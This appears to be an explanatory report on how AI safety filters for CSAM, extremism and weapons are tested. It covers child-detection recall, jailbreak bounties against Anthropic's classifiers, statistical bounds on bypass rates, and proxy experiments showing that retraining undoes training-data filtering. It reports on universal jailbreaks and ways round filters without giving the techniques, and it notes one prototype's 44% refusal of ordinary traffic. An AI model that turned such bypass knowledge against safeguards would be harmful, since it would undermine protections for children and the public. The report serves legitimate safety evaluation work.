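The card's results table has no separate row for sexual content involving minors. OpenAI mentions "multiple evaluation stacks for higher-risk categories around minors" but publishes no results from them, so readers can't tell from the card whether the system handles such content better or worse than extremism. OpenAI's tests of its gpt-oss-safeguard text models covered both categories, and neither was consistently harder. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a newer card, for ChatGPT Images 2.6.

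### Why there is no public CSAM test set

Outsiders can usually check a developer's figures for an extremism filter by collecting propaganda and running their own test, but they can't do this for a CSAM filter. Publishing a test set would mean distributing abuse images, and Rodriguez and colleagues note that each viewing harms the children in them again. Kale and colleagues report that no standard CSAM evaluation dataset exists, because it is illegal to access the data.

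Text filters are easier to test than image filters in the US, because the federal definition of CSAM covers only visual depictions. OpenAI used samples of public text to test its moderation model's category for sexual content involving minors. The model does not check images for that category.

To test a filter on child sexual abuse images, a developer needs help from an organisation that may lawfully hold them. A hotline can give the developer secure access for a limited purpose, as NCMEC did for OpenAI, or an authorised partner can run the test, as Thorn's partners do.

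Outsiders can't examine the test images, repeat the test, or fairly compare classifiers that different organisations tested on different collections. Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers trained on other data, such as the UK's Child Abuse Image Database, to perform differently from OpenAI's.

A collection of past cases also reflects the abuse that investigators have already found. It may include few children from some groups, and older cases contain no AI-generated images. Safe Online, a fund for projects against online child abuse, reports that evaluators at the University of Bristol found detection tools often did worse on victims from under-represented backgrounds. A key cause was a lack of diversity in the training data. The evaluators also found no diverse benchmark for comparing the tools.

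Separate results for each group would reveal some of these gaps. OpenAI's breakdown by race showed the classifier's low recall for images tagged as Black, though Rodriguez and colleagues caution that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance. Tech Policy Press suggests that developers also report results separately for photographs and AI-generated images. This matters for OpenAI's classifier, which Newsroom America says has a specific signal for material that may be AI-generated.

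One solution would be for a hotline to keep a secret test set and run every company's classifier on it. The US standards agency NIST already does something similar for software that estimates age from faces. Companies submit their software, and NIST runs it on images it does not release. A CSAM version would need money and staff, and people would have to label more abuse images, which can traumatise them. It would also need the companies' cooperation, and Tech Policy Press points out that the few sellers in this market have little incentive to publish rigorous evaluations.

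### How many children a 94% filter misses

Ordinary pictures of children are legal to possess, so researchers can test child detection openly. Child detection also matters for safety, because a developer that follows Thorn's advice to keep pictures of children separate from adult sexual content in training data must first find them among millions or billions of pictures.

Creţu and colleagues counted an image as showing a child if it depicted anyone under 18, even in a drawing or with only part of the body visible. Their main test used 10,000 captioned images of people from CC3M, a public collection of pictures from the web. Of these, 1,675 showed a child and 8,262 did not. The labellers disagreed about the other 63, which the researchers left out. A smaller test used 2,000 images from LAION-Face, a collection of pictures containing faces, and 237 of them showed a child.

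Some of the methods estimated age from faces or bodies. Others searched captions for words from a list, or asked an AI model whether the image or caption indicated a child. Captions helped when the face was hidden or too small, but the longest word lists also caused odd mistakes. For example, a search for "brat" flags every caption containing "celebration".

| Test | Method | Children found | Other images wrongly flagged | Precision |
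|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | AI model reads the caption | 58.8% | 5.9% | 66.7% |
| CC3M | AI model examines the image | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.0% |
| CC3M | AI model uses both, plus a word list | 93.9% | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| LAION-Face | AI model reads the caption | 67.5% | 7.0% | 56.5% |
| LAION-Face | Amazon's age estimator examines the image | 86.1% | 7.1% | 62.2% |
| LAION-Face | Amazon's estimator plus the caption reader | 92.4% | 13.3% | 48.5% |

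The combined methods flag an image if either part detects a child, which raises both recall and false positives. On CC3M, the best method found about 100 more children than the image-only model, but it also wrongly flagged about 2,000 more pictures, or 20 for each extra child.

Creţu and colleagues then used the best CC3M method to filter the whole collection of 2,267,817 images. They estimated that 41.9% of these contained people and that 16.9% of the pictures of people showed a child, which makes about 160,600 pictures of children. The filter misses 6.1% of them:

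2,267,817 × 0.419 × 0.169 × 0.061 ≈ 9,800

The filter removed 27.2% of the collection, or about 617,000 images, but at least 9,800 pictures of children remained. Roughly three-quarters of the removed images showed no child, so the filter's precision on the full collection was about 24%. Its precision was 35% in the test, where every picture contained people and children were more common.

The same method did worse on LAION-Face, where it found 87.3% of the pictures of children. Amazon's estimator combined with the caption reader would have found more, but labelling all 34.3 million images that way would have taken an estimated 11,920 days. The faster method left an estimated 519,000 pictures of children in the dataset. That estimate is uncertain because the 87.3% comes from a test with only 237 pictures of children and could be off by about four points in either direction.

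Image generators often train on far larger collections. If 7% of 2 billion images showed children and a filter missed 6.1% of those, about 8.5 million images of children would remain. Creţu and colleagues trained image generators on the filtered collections to test whether a model can learn enough from the remaining pictures.

### Labelling terrorist content

People usually agree on whether a picture shows a child. In the CC3M test, the labellers agreed on more than 99% of images. They have more reason to disagree about terrorist content, because the right label can depend on who posted something and why. In the PolicyShiftGuard tests, which covered many kinds of content, people gave the expected answer only 89% of the time, even with written policies to follow.

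Simple agreement rates can make labels look more reliable than they are. If two people each label 5% of items as terrorist content at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them, mostly because both call nearly everything harmless. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Here *a* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. If the two labellers agree on 95% of items, κ is (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.47. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Unreliable labels also distort the filter's score. If a tenth of the items labelled as terrorist content are really harmless, a perfect filter will appear to have 90% recall.

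Ambiguous words add to the disagreement. Meta used to treat the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", as praise whenever someone used it for a person on its list of dangerous individuals. In 2024 its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, concluded that this rule was too broad. The word has several meanings, and people also use it in news reports and academic discussion. A filter trained on labels that followed Meta's old rule could score well on a test labelled the same way and still block journalism.

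A classifier can also work well in one language and badly in another. The consultancy BSR reviewed Meta's moderation of posts about the May 2021 fighting in Israel and Gaza. It found that Meta's tools detected potentially violating posts at a much higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew, and that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. A test needs enough examples in each language to show this kind of gap, and the results should beread separately for each language. If a test has 900 English examples and 100 Arabic ones, recall of 95% in English and 60% in Arabic gives an overall recall of 91.5%, which hides the weaker Arabic result.

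News reports, research and counter-speech (posts that argue against extremism) need separate results too, because they often quote the material they discuss. HateCheck, a 2021 set of test cases for hate-speech classifiers, includes posts that quote hateful statements in order to condemn them. Several of the classifiers tested on it wrongly flagged most of these posts. A terrorism classifier that relies on vocabulary could make the same mistake. Testers can check for it by pairing a propaganda clip with a news report that uses the same footage.

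High accuracy on one type of propaganda can give a misleading impression of how well a filter handles the whole category. In 2018 the UK Home Office announced a tool that it said detected 94% of Islamic State propaganda videos with 99.995% accuracy. It expected the tool to flag about 50 of every million randomly chosen videos for human review. On the hypothetical service with 10 million items a day, 100 of them harmful, the tool would produce about 500 false alarms and 94 correct flags. Its precision would be about 16%, far better than the 1% in the original example. But the developers trained the tool on Islamic State videos, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would detect a far-right livestream or an AI-generated poster. Accuracy is also a poor measure when harmful items are rare, because a filter that never flagged anything on this service would be 99.999% accurate.

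### Users who keep trying

A good labelled test predicts how a filter will perform on content that resembles the examples. It can also rule out a bad filter with little effort, since one that misses ordinary examples is unlikely to stop a determined user. But a filter that passes may still fail against that user, who changes the request after each refusal, because a fixed set of examples doesn't test for this.

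OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 similarly limits its results to "a fixed adversarial test set" and the safeguards in place at the time. In the sexual content category, 0.52% of the prompts produced a forbidden image. If each new attempt independently had that same chance of producing a forbidden image, a user would have about an even chance of getting at least one in 134 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent. A user may learn from each refusal and succeed much sooner, or the provider may close the account long before the 134th attempt. To find out which happens, a developer needs testers who respond to the filter as such a user would.

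## Tests by people trying to defeat the filters

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce something its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on nearly every question in a subject, so anyone who has one is in effect using a model without safeguards. Developers of weapons filters worry about these most, because building a weapon takes many steps and a single answer is of little help. Developers pay people to look for universal jailbreaks to learn how hard they are to find.

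### Designing an adversarial test

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that tests its safeguards and uses the result to decide whether to release its AI system. The developer first defines the person its safeguards have to stop, a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Experts then write harmful requests that such a person would need to make.

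The developer also has to define a successful attack, because a model may give a vague or partial answer instead of a full one. Graders compare each answer with the one the same model gives when its safeguards are off. An answer scores 0 if it is no help and 1 if it is as helpful as the answer given without safeguards.

The testers should be more capable on average than the people they stand in for, have at least as much time, money and access, and be paid enough to keep trying. Otherwise they may fail only because they gave up early. Account bans are awkward to include because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time attacking the filter. Clymer and colleagues suggest leaving the accounts open, telling testers when they would have been banned, and adding a time penalty for each ban. A separate team estimates the penalty by measuring how long it takes to regain access after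 a ban.

Each tester's results form a curve showing how many requests they got past the safeguards after a given number of hours. The developer compares that effort with the time the model would save an attacker. Suppose a harmful project takes a novice 30 weeks alone and 20 weeks with an unprotected model. The protected model saves no time if defeating the safeguards takes 12 weeks, but it still saves eight weeks if defeating them takes two. The developer then estimates how many people would be willing to spend that long, calculates the expected harm, and withholds the model if that harm exceeds a limit set beforehand. After release, the testers keep attacking, and the developer has to repair the safeguards or restrict access before the estimate reaches the limit.

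The estimate is at most as precise as the experts' guesses about how many people would spend months on such a project. It also has to account for sharing, since a novice who can buy a jailbreak doesn't need to find one. The developer in the example therefore rewards people who report jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay.

### The 2025 trials of Constitutional Classifiers

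Anthropic tested a prototype of its weapons filter with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filter blocked them at least three times.

Over two months, testers tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten and smaller sums for partial success. It paid out $95,000 in total. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. For most of the programme, testers could resubmit once after hearing which answers had passed, which is more feedback than a real attacker would get.

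None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six at the half-detail standard. When graders required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report contained more than five answers, and the best tester's reports together contained six. The results depended heavily on the choice of questions, since the hardest was answered in four reports and the easiest in more than 30.

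Anthropic says testers spent more than 3,000 hours in total. Sharma and colleagues estimate 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, but warn that their estimate may be too high because it relies partly on testers' self-reported hours.

One report at first seemed to contain answers to everything. Anthropic found that a software error had let through some text the classifier had flagged, and did not count the report against the classifier. That is a fair way to judge the classifier, but a real attacker would still have received the answers.

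A more serious limitation is that the prototype behind the trial's best-known result refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic, so no company could have released it. The best-known figures, a 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals and 23.7% more computation, come from the improved version. That version covered only chemical weapons, and the paper tested it with automated attacks rather than people. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the full range of weapons in the trial, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

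In February 2025, Anthropic opened a week-long public demonstration in which people could try to defeat a chemical-weapons version of the filter. It had eight questions, which participants had to pass in order. Nearly 14,000 people tried it, and the 339 who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people or teams did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another came close, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

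The conditions helped the attackers. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic also made no fixes during the week, whereas on a live service it could investigate users who kept setting off the classifiers. But a released product has to withstand attacks for much longer than a week.

### The 2026 successor

For the next version, Cunningham and colleagues ran new bounties on the old design and on three successive replacements. The top prizes were $25,000 to $35,000. They counted high-risk weaknesses, meaning methods that got at least half-detail answers to more than five of eight questions.

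| Design | Test queries | High-risk weaknesses | Per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Small classifier in front of a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 |
| Probe in front of a classifier (final) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 |

Four of the 13 weaknesses in the old design worked on all eight questions, and testers needed 27 hours on average to find them. The first replacement had one such weakness, which took 100 hours to find. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and found only one weakness. They found it after 30 hours, and it did not work on all eight questions.

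The progress in the last column looks steadier than the counts can support. At the old design's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. At the third design's rate, the average would be 1.7, with about a 50% chance of one or none. So the final design is probably harder to defeat than the original, but there is hardly any evidence that it improves on the version before it. Since the final design costs far less to run, just matching that version would be a good result.

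Results for the third design also depended on who tested it. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak, but expert testers outside the bounty did, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### How much a test with no successes can show

There is a standard way to put a number on a run of failures. Suppose each of *n* independent attempts has the same probability *q* of success. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* that makes this chance 5%:

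(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *q* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

In the 2025 trial, 183 active testers failed to find a universal jailbreak. If each tester counts as one attempt, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/183, or about 1.6%. If 10,000 similar people attacked a released product, up to about 160 might succeed.

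Each tester's queries are steps in a single search, so they are not independent attempts. Counting them as independent would lower the bound for the 2026 design to one in 66,000, since testers found no universal jailbreak in 198,000 queries.

Counting testers is better, but the assumption still fails because people who adapt get better with time. In the public challenge, all four successes came in the last two days of seven, which would happen less than 1% of the time if success were equally likely on every day. Part of the reason is that eight questions take a while to work through. If the challenge had closed after five days, it would have recorded no successes.

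Testers also differ in skill, so a bound on the average tester's success is weak evidence about how the best one would do. One success can be enough for everyone, because the person who finds a method can publish it. For a product with millions of users, how soon someone finds and publishes a method matters more than what fraction of users could have found it themselves. If a particular group of testers fails to defeat a filter in 3,000 hours, that supports the claim that defeating it takes a lot of effort, but it can't show that no method exists.

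### Results for the 2026 models

Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran a public bounty on its cybersecurity safeguards. According to SC Media, participants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found two methods that worked on particular, simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak. Later that month, a bypass led to the US export controls.

Anthropic also reported that under 5% of Fable 5 sessions switched to a less capable model. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, points out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption to users, not a false positive rate.

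Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Fable 5.1 grades jailbreaks by how much they add to what the attacker could already do, how many tasks they work on, how much labour it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily others could obtain them. Anthropic says it found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or Fable 5. The standard for "critical" is demanding, given that the US government thought the Fable 5 bypass serious enough for export controls.

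Outside firms tested Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged one to be permitted work, and six produced nothing that ran. In the remaining four the testers did end up with a working attack, of which Fable 5.1 had supplied only part.
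- 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.
- Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 200 questions and got useful information on two, both of which had legitimate uses as well as harmful ones.

Seventy-four hours is far less than the thousands of hours spent in 2025, but professionals who know the field well may achieve more per hour than a large open group.

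OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to make sure that old weaknesses have not returned, and attacks each new model with its latest automated tools. The reruns are useful for catching relapses but are weak evidence of how a model will handle new attacks.

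Government testers have been less reassuring. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that safeguards were improving but still vulnerable. In February 2026, a month after Cunningham and colleagues published their results, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation makes estimates of how many hours of human work it takes to break a safeguard less reliable, because an attacker with the right tool may need far fewer hours.

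### Guidance and the case for outside testers

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, recommends that a developer begin by writing down what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop. The developer then lists the safeguards, including those that control who gets access and those that keep protection up to date. It gathers evidence, plans regular retests and decides whether all this justifies a release. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds that a developer should tie its measurements to thresholds, so that outsiders can see why a result led to a release or a delay.

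AISI wants third parties either to gather the evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered. As the trials above show, a developer that wants to release a model chooses the questions, testers, hours and definition of success, and each choice can make a filter look stronger. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, complains that developers measure safety privately, against standards they set themselves, and have no obligation to publish the results.

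An outside firm hired by the developer is only partly independent. Trajectory Labs worked under contract to Anthropic, and Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and judged the significance of the firm's 11 reports. Government institutes are more independent. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI have jointly red-teamed OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, but under voluntary agreements.

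Developers can object that outside testing reveals weaknesses and commercially sensitive designs to more people. AISI accepts that not everyone involved needs every detail and suggests that developers publish a redacted version of their reasoning.

### What exists for terrorist content

Developers can often lawfully test whether a model will produce terrorist content by having it generate the prohibited output. Trials like those for weapons would therefore be possible, but few have appeared. In *Closing the Gap*, Heath (2026) reviewed how the main laboratories handle the subject. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists extremism as a category of disallowed content, and Anthropic's for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 mentions it as a red-teaming scenario, but neither defines it. Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash has no similar language. Heath, who works as a red-teamer for OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks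 the three companies' frameworks for severe risks should treat terrorism as a separate risk, which none of them does.

The clearest pre-release figure for a whole system is still the one for ChatGPT Images 2.5, which produced no forbidden extremist images in a test that may have used only 39 fixed prompts. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 describes a test that is closer to adaptive. Policy experts described a user's aims and tactics, another Claude model played that user over a long conversation, and graders checked whether Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout. Fable 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 on violent extremism without the standing instructions that Anthropic gives it in its own app. Reviewers found it slightly more willing to speak in the voice of an extremist.

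These conversations took place without the extra safeguards that Anthropic runs on its live service, so the result describes the model's trained behaviour and doesn't show how much a filter would have caught. There was also no count of human hours and no bounty.

Outsiders have done more testing, mostly on models already in use. The nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism reports in *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) that it sent almost 2,500 single prompts to 27 models. About a third of the responses gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds, and 57% were full refusals. The models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but only around a third of those about some other weapons. Compliance with identical technical requests ranged from 17% to 42%, depending on how the user presented them. Two open-weight models whose safety training had been removed complied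 with 89% and 100% of requests.

The benchmark used only English prompts, covered 26 of the 151 uses that the organisation has catalogued, and included no follow-up prompts. An attacker who persisted would probably succeed more often. Tech Against Terrorism also offers to help developers with pre-release testing, so it has some interest in showing that they need it, but safeguards also failed at meaningful rates in two earlier academic studies. A 2024 West Point study, cited by Heath, put 2,250 requests to five platforms. *XGUARD* (Abishethvarman and colleagues, 2025) built a set of 3,840 prompts and graded failures by severity instead of marking each answer safe or unsafe.

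Better material for such tests is on the way. GIFCT (2025) has set out realistic scenarios for terrorist misuse of AI. The Christchurch Call Foundation and Digital Public Square are building a benchmark from simulated conversations, which they describe in Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*

Priorities explain part of the gap. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, CAISI's agreements with the major laboratories cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not terrorism as such. Another reason is that some harms are difficult to measure. Graders can check whether an answer about a weapon has half the technical detail of an unprotected model's answer, but they have no comparable scale for a recruitment speech, whose danger depends on who hears it and whether it persuades them. A bounty for attack planning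 would be fairly easy to design, but one for propaganda would first need an agreed definition of success.

### Attacks on CSAM filters stop short

An attack on an image generator's CSAM filter succeeds only if the generator produces the image, and producing it is a crime. A company therefore can't invite hundreds of outsiders to try, or pay anyone who succeeds. Testers can send prompts to the input check with the generator switched off and count how many pass, but this doesn't show what the model would have generated or whether the output check would have caught it.

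Text models allow somewhat more testing. Claude produces only text, and Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 reports that, without the app's standing instructions, the model responded harmlessly to 99.90% of single harmful requests about child safety. Also without them, it behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of long conversations with a simulated user, with a margin of six points. With the instructions, that figure rose to 100%. The two tests are graded differently, and a long conversation offers more chances to fail, but the gap suggests that tests of single prompts can miss failures that appear in long conversations.

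Anthropic also tested whether the model would help someone build systems for generating or distributing abuse material. A small number of responses gave some technical help, and fewer did once the testers added other safeguards from the live service.

Authorised testers in the UK could eventually complete attacks on image generators, but AISI expects there to be few of them. If five testers attacked a model and all failed, the exact form of the bound would still allow a success rate of up to 45% among similar testers, since 0.55 to the fifth power is about 0.05. Long hours, great skill and automated tools could make up for some of the shortage of testers. A single success would be far more informative, because it would prove that the safeguard can fail and give the developer something to repair.

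## Experiments with harmless stand-ins for illegal content

A developer that can't lawfully complete an attack on its own CSAM safeguards can test a proxy concept instead. This is a harmless combination that stands in for the illegal one, and researchers measure how easily a model produces it. In the main study of this kind, Creţu and colleagues used a child wearing glasses to test whether removing pictures of children from training data would stop an image generator from producing sexual images of children.

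### How models combine concepts

An image generator can draw a chair shaped like an avocado without any such chair in its training data, because it has learned avocados and chairs separately. Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation. Because of it, removing every abuse image from the training data is not enough to prevent a model from generating such images. This is why Thorn advises keeping pictures of children apart from adult sexual content, and Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* acknowledges the same risk.

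Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, used simple shapes to study the ability to combine features in new ways. Each image showed a large or small, red or blue circle or triangle. They trained small image generators on four of the eight combinations, then asked the models to produce the other four. The models learned the combinations that differed from the closest training images in one feature after about 20 passes through the data. The small blue triangle, which differed in two features, took about 40 passes.

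That last ability appeared suddenly because the model had to get shape, colour and size right at the same time. A model that gets each one right half the time gets all three right only 12.5% of the time, but this rises to 73% when it gets each one right 90% of the time.

Okawa and colleagues also varied the number of examples and found that the models learned to change an object's shape only once the examples passed a certain number. A developer might therefore not need a perfect filter, as long as the number of examples it misses stays below that threshold. But the researchers warned against applying their results directly to large models.

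In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024), Verma, Rassin and colleagues looked for such a threshold in versions of Stable Diffusion by comparing hundreds of people and art styles that appeared in the training data at different frequencies. The models began to imitate a face or style recognisably once it appeared in 200 to 600 training images.

The limit of 600 pictures for one person's face may not apply to a category as broad as children, but if it did, a filter would have to be almost perfect. CC3M, the smaller collection that Creţu and colleagues filtered, held about 160,600 pictures of children, so leaving only 600 would require a recall of 99.6%. For a collection of 2 billion images, 7% of them showing children, the required recall would be 99.9996%. The best filter tested on CC3M found 94% of the pictures of children.

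*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) also supports the idea that models can form new combinations. It describes a method that used generators of coloured digits and celebrity faces to produce combinations missing from the training data.

### The security game and the number of attempts

Creţu and colleagues borrowed the idea of a security game from cryptography. One round has four steps:

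1. The attacker takes the model, either unchanged or after training it further.
2. The attacker chooses a prompt and the random noise from which the image will start.
3. The model generates an image.
4. A judge decides whether the image shows what the attacker wanted. If it does, the attacker wins.

The judge can also apply stricter conditions, such as photographic realism or the likeness of a particular person. With a closed-weight model, an attacker can usually choose only the prompt, although some providers sell further training as a service.

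The measure of difficulty is the number of attempts an attacker needs. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The difficulty is the smallest *n* for which

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ ≥ *α*

where *α* is a chosen probability. Creţu and colleagues set it at 95%, which gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *r*)

If a quarter of attempts succeed, the right-hand side is 10.4, so the attacker needs 11 attempts. If one in a hundred succeeds, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the attacker needs 299.

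The attacker's total time is the time spent on further training plus *n* times the time per attempt. A developer could require that total to exceed some long period, such as 20 years. For a closed-weight model, the developer would have to make *n* very large. For an open-weight model, Creţu and colleagues argue that the further training should take about as much effort as building the model from scratch.

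### Models trained with and without pictures of children

Creţu and colleagues filtered out images of children rather than adult sexual content because "under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". An earlier team had removed all pictures of people from a training set and could not get the resulting model to draw anyone, but few customers would want such a generator. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 had removed the images that scored highest for sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, but other researchers still got sexual images from the model.

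Creţu and colleagues filtered two collections, CC3M and the larger LAION-Face. For each, they trained one model on the full collection and another on the filtered version, which still contained the images of children that the filter had missed. They kept the starting weights, data order and settings the same, so that any difference between the two models would come from the filter.

The models were small and used the design of Stable Diffusion 1, which is popular with offenders. Training on each collection took about five days on four graphics processors, or roughly 480 processor-hours, compared with tens of thousands for the original. As is common in the industry, the researchers trained only the part that generates the image and reused existing components to process prompts and to encode and decode images.

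Glasses stood in for sexual conduct in the proxy. Like nudity, they can affect how recognisable a person is and whether a viewer sees that person as a child. The filtered models still learned from pictures of adults wearing glasses, just as a commercial model might learn from adult sexual content after its developer removed images of children from the training data.

Creţu and colleagues recruited 1,135 adults through the survey site Prolific to act as the judge in step 4, and each rated 12 images. The raters gave their confidence that an image showed a child wearing glasses, on a scale from −3 to 3, and estimated the person's age. A rating of 1 or more, meaning at least slight confidence, counted as a success. The main experiments produced 2,400 images, with about five ratings for each.

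### Results after filtering

Filtering made the proxy only slightly harder to generate. The table shows the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of success and the average age raters perceived in the successful images.

| Model and attack | Attempts, CC3M | Attempts, LAION-Face | Average age, CC3M | Average age, LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, ordinary prompts | Baseline | Baseline | 7.6 | 7.4 |
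| Filtered, ordinary prompts | 12 | 9 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Filtered, prompts improved by a program | 9 | 7 | 14.6 | 13.9 |
| Filtered, then trained on 1,000 pictures of children | Baseline plus 1 | Same as baseline | 11.3 | 9.9 |

Twelve attempts is only a few more than the unfiltered model needed, and corresponds to a success rate of about 22% to 24% per attempt. The counts of nine and seven understate the effort the automated attack took, because they leave out the images the program generated while searching for a good prompt.

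Filtering had a clearer effect on age. After adjusting for image style and quality, Creţu and colleagues found that filtering made the children generated from ordinary prompts look 7.9 years older on CC3M and 7.3 on LAION-Face. An image of someone who looked 16 still counted as a success, as it would under most laws on CSAM, so the attempt counts don't measure how much harder it became to generate a younger child.

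Creţu and colleagues take the lower counts on LAION-Face as a sign that larger training sets make the combination easier, which would be a concern for commercial models. But the two collections differ in other ways that could also explain the result. The filter worked less well on LAION-Face, leaving children in about 2% of the remaining images, compared with about 0.6% on CC3M. Every picture in LAION-Face also contains a face.

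Further training removed most of the filter's effect. After training on 1,000 ordinary pictures of children, the filtered CC3M model needed one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the filtered LAION-Face model needed no extra attempts. The children in the filtered models' images still looked about three years older than those in the unfiltered models' images.

Creţu and colleagues also adapted the models to three child actors who had become famous after the collections were made. Filtered and unfiltered models did not differ significantly in how often raters saw a child wearing glasses or in how well the images matched the actor. This evidence is weaker than the main results because it comes from 120 images and five raters within the team. The researchers thought it unethical to show the images to outsiders without the children's consent. They also questioned their own use of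 the actors' public photographs and promised to delete the adapted models.

### What a perfect filter would do

A better detector would leave fewer images of children in the training data, so Creţu and colleagues also tested the equivalent of a perfect filter. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained, so the training data contained no pictures of it.

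Prompts alone never produced the character Sprigatito, even when the researchers tried 20 detailed descriptions five times each. After further training on 200 pictures of the character, the model drew Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 images. The name contains the Spanish word for kitten, which might have helped, so the researchers repeated the test with the letters scrambled. With the scrambled name and more extensive retraining, the model succeeded in 85 of 100 images.

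A perfect filter could therefore work well against someone who can only write prompts but fail against someone who can retrain the model. The evidence is limited, because one researcher judged the images and a cartoon cat is much simpler than a realistic scene with people. Okawa and colleagues had found that further training often failed to give their models a missing ability, but they deliberately chose training data that led the models to confuse one property with another.

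### Side effects on ordinary images

Filtering out images of children also removes whatever else tends to appear in them. Creţu and colleagues asked each model for 50 images of a playground, 50 of a mother and 50 of a woman.

The filtered LAION-Face model produced far fewer recognisable playgrounds. The filtered CC3M model showed no significant loss, probably because 58% of CC3M's images contain no people and many images of empty playgrounds remained after filtering. Mothers looked 12.5 years older in the CC3M model's images and 8.8 years older in the LAION-Face model's. The LAION-Face model's pictures of women and mothers were also more likely to look like paintings or dolls instead of photographs.

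Some of this damage could have come from the many pictures that the filter wrongly removed, so Creţu and colleagues trained more models with a filter that made fewer such mistakes. On LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked significantly older and women no longer looked more stylised, but on CC3M the new filter led to fewer playgrounds.

Most of these changes did not show up in a standard score for image quality, which differed significantly in only two of eight comparisons. A developer that checks only an overall score could therefore release a model without noticing them. Larger training sets would probably bring back the playgrounds, but Creţu and colleagues expect the shift in how mothers look to remain, because the filter removes some kinds of pictures of mothers more often than others.

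### Why the protection differs for closed and open models

Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filtering gives closed-weight models limited protection and open-weight models none.

With a closed-weight model, the attacker has to keep writing prompts, and a user can make 12 attempts in minutes. But each extra attempt also gives the provider's other checks another chance to work. Suppose a monitor catches a share *d* of attempts, blocks them and closes the account the first time. The chance that the attacker gets an image before losing the account is

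*r*(1 − *d*) / [1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*)]

If the monitor catches 30% of attempts, and the rest succeed half the time, an attacker who keeps trying until they succeed or are caught gets an image in 54% of cases. If filtering lowers the success rate of uncaught attempts to 22%, the attacker gets an image in 34% of cases. This is a useful reduction, though Creţu and colleagues point out that attackers can open several accounts.

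With an open-weight model, an attacker can put the missing concept back through further training. This took the researchers less than an hour, but by their standard it should take about as much effort as training from scratch. "No protection" slightly overstates the result, since the children still looked about three years older. But the researchers tested only one short round of training, and an attacker could do more.

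### The experiment with blond hair and glasses

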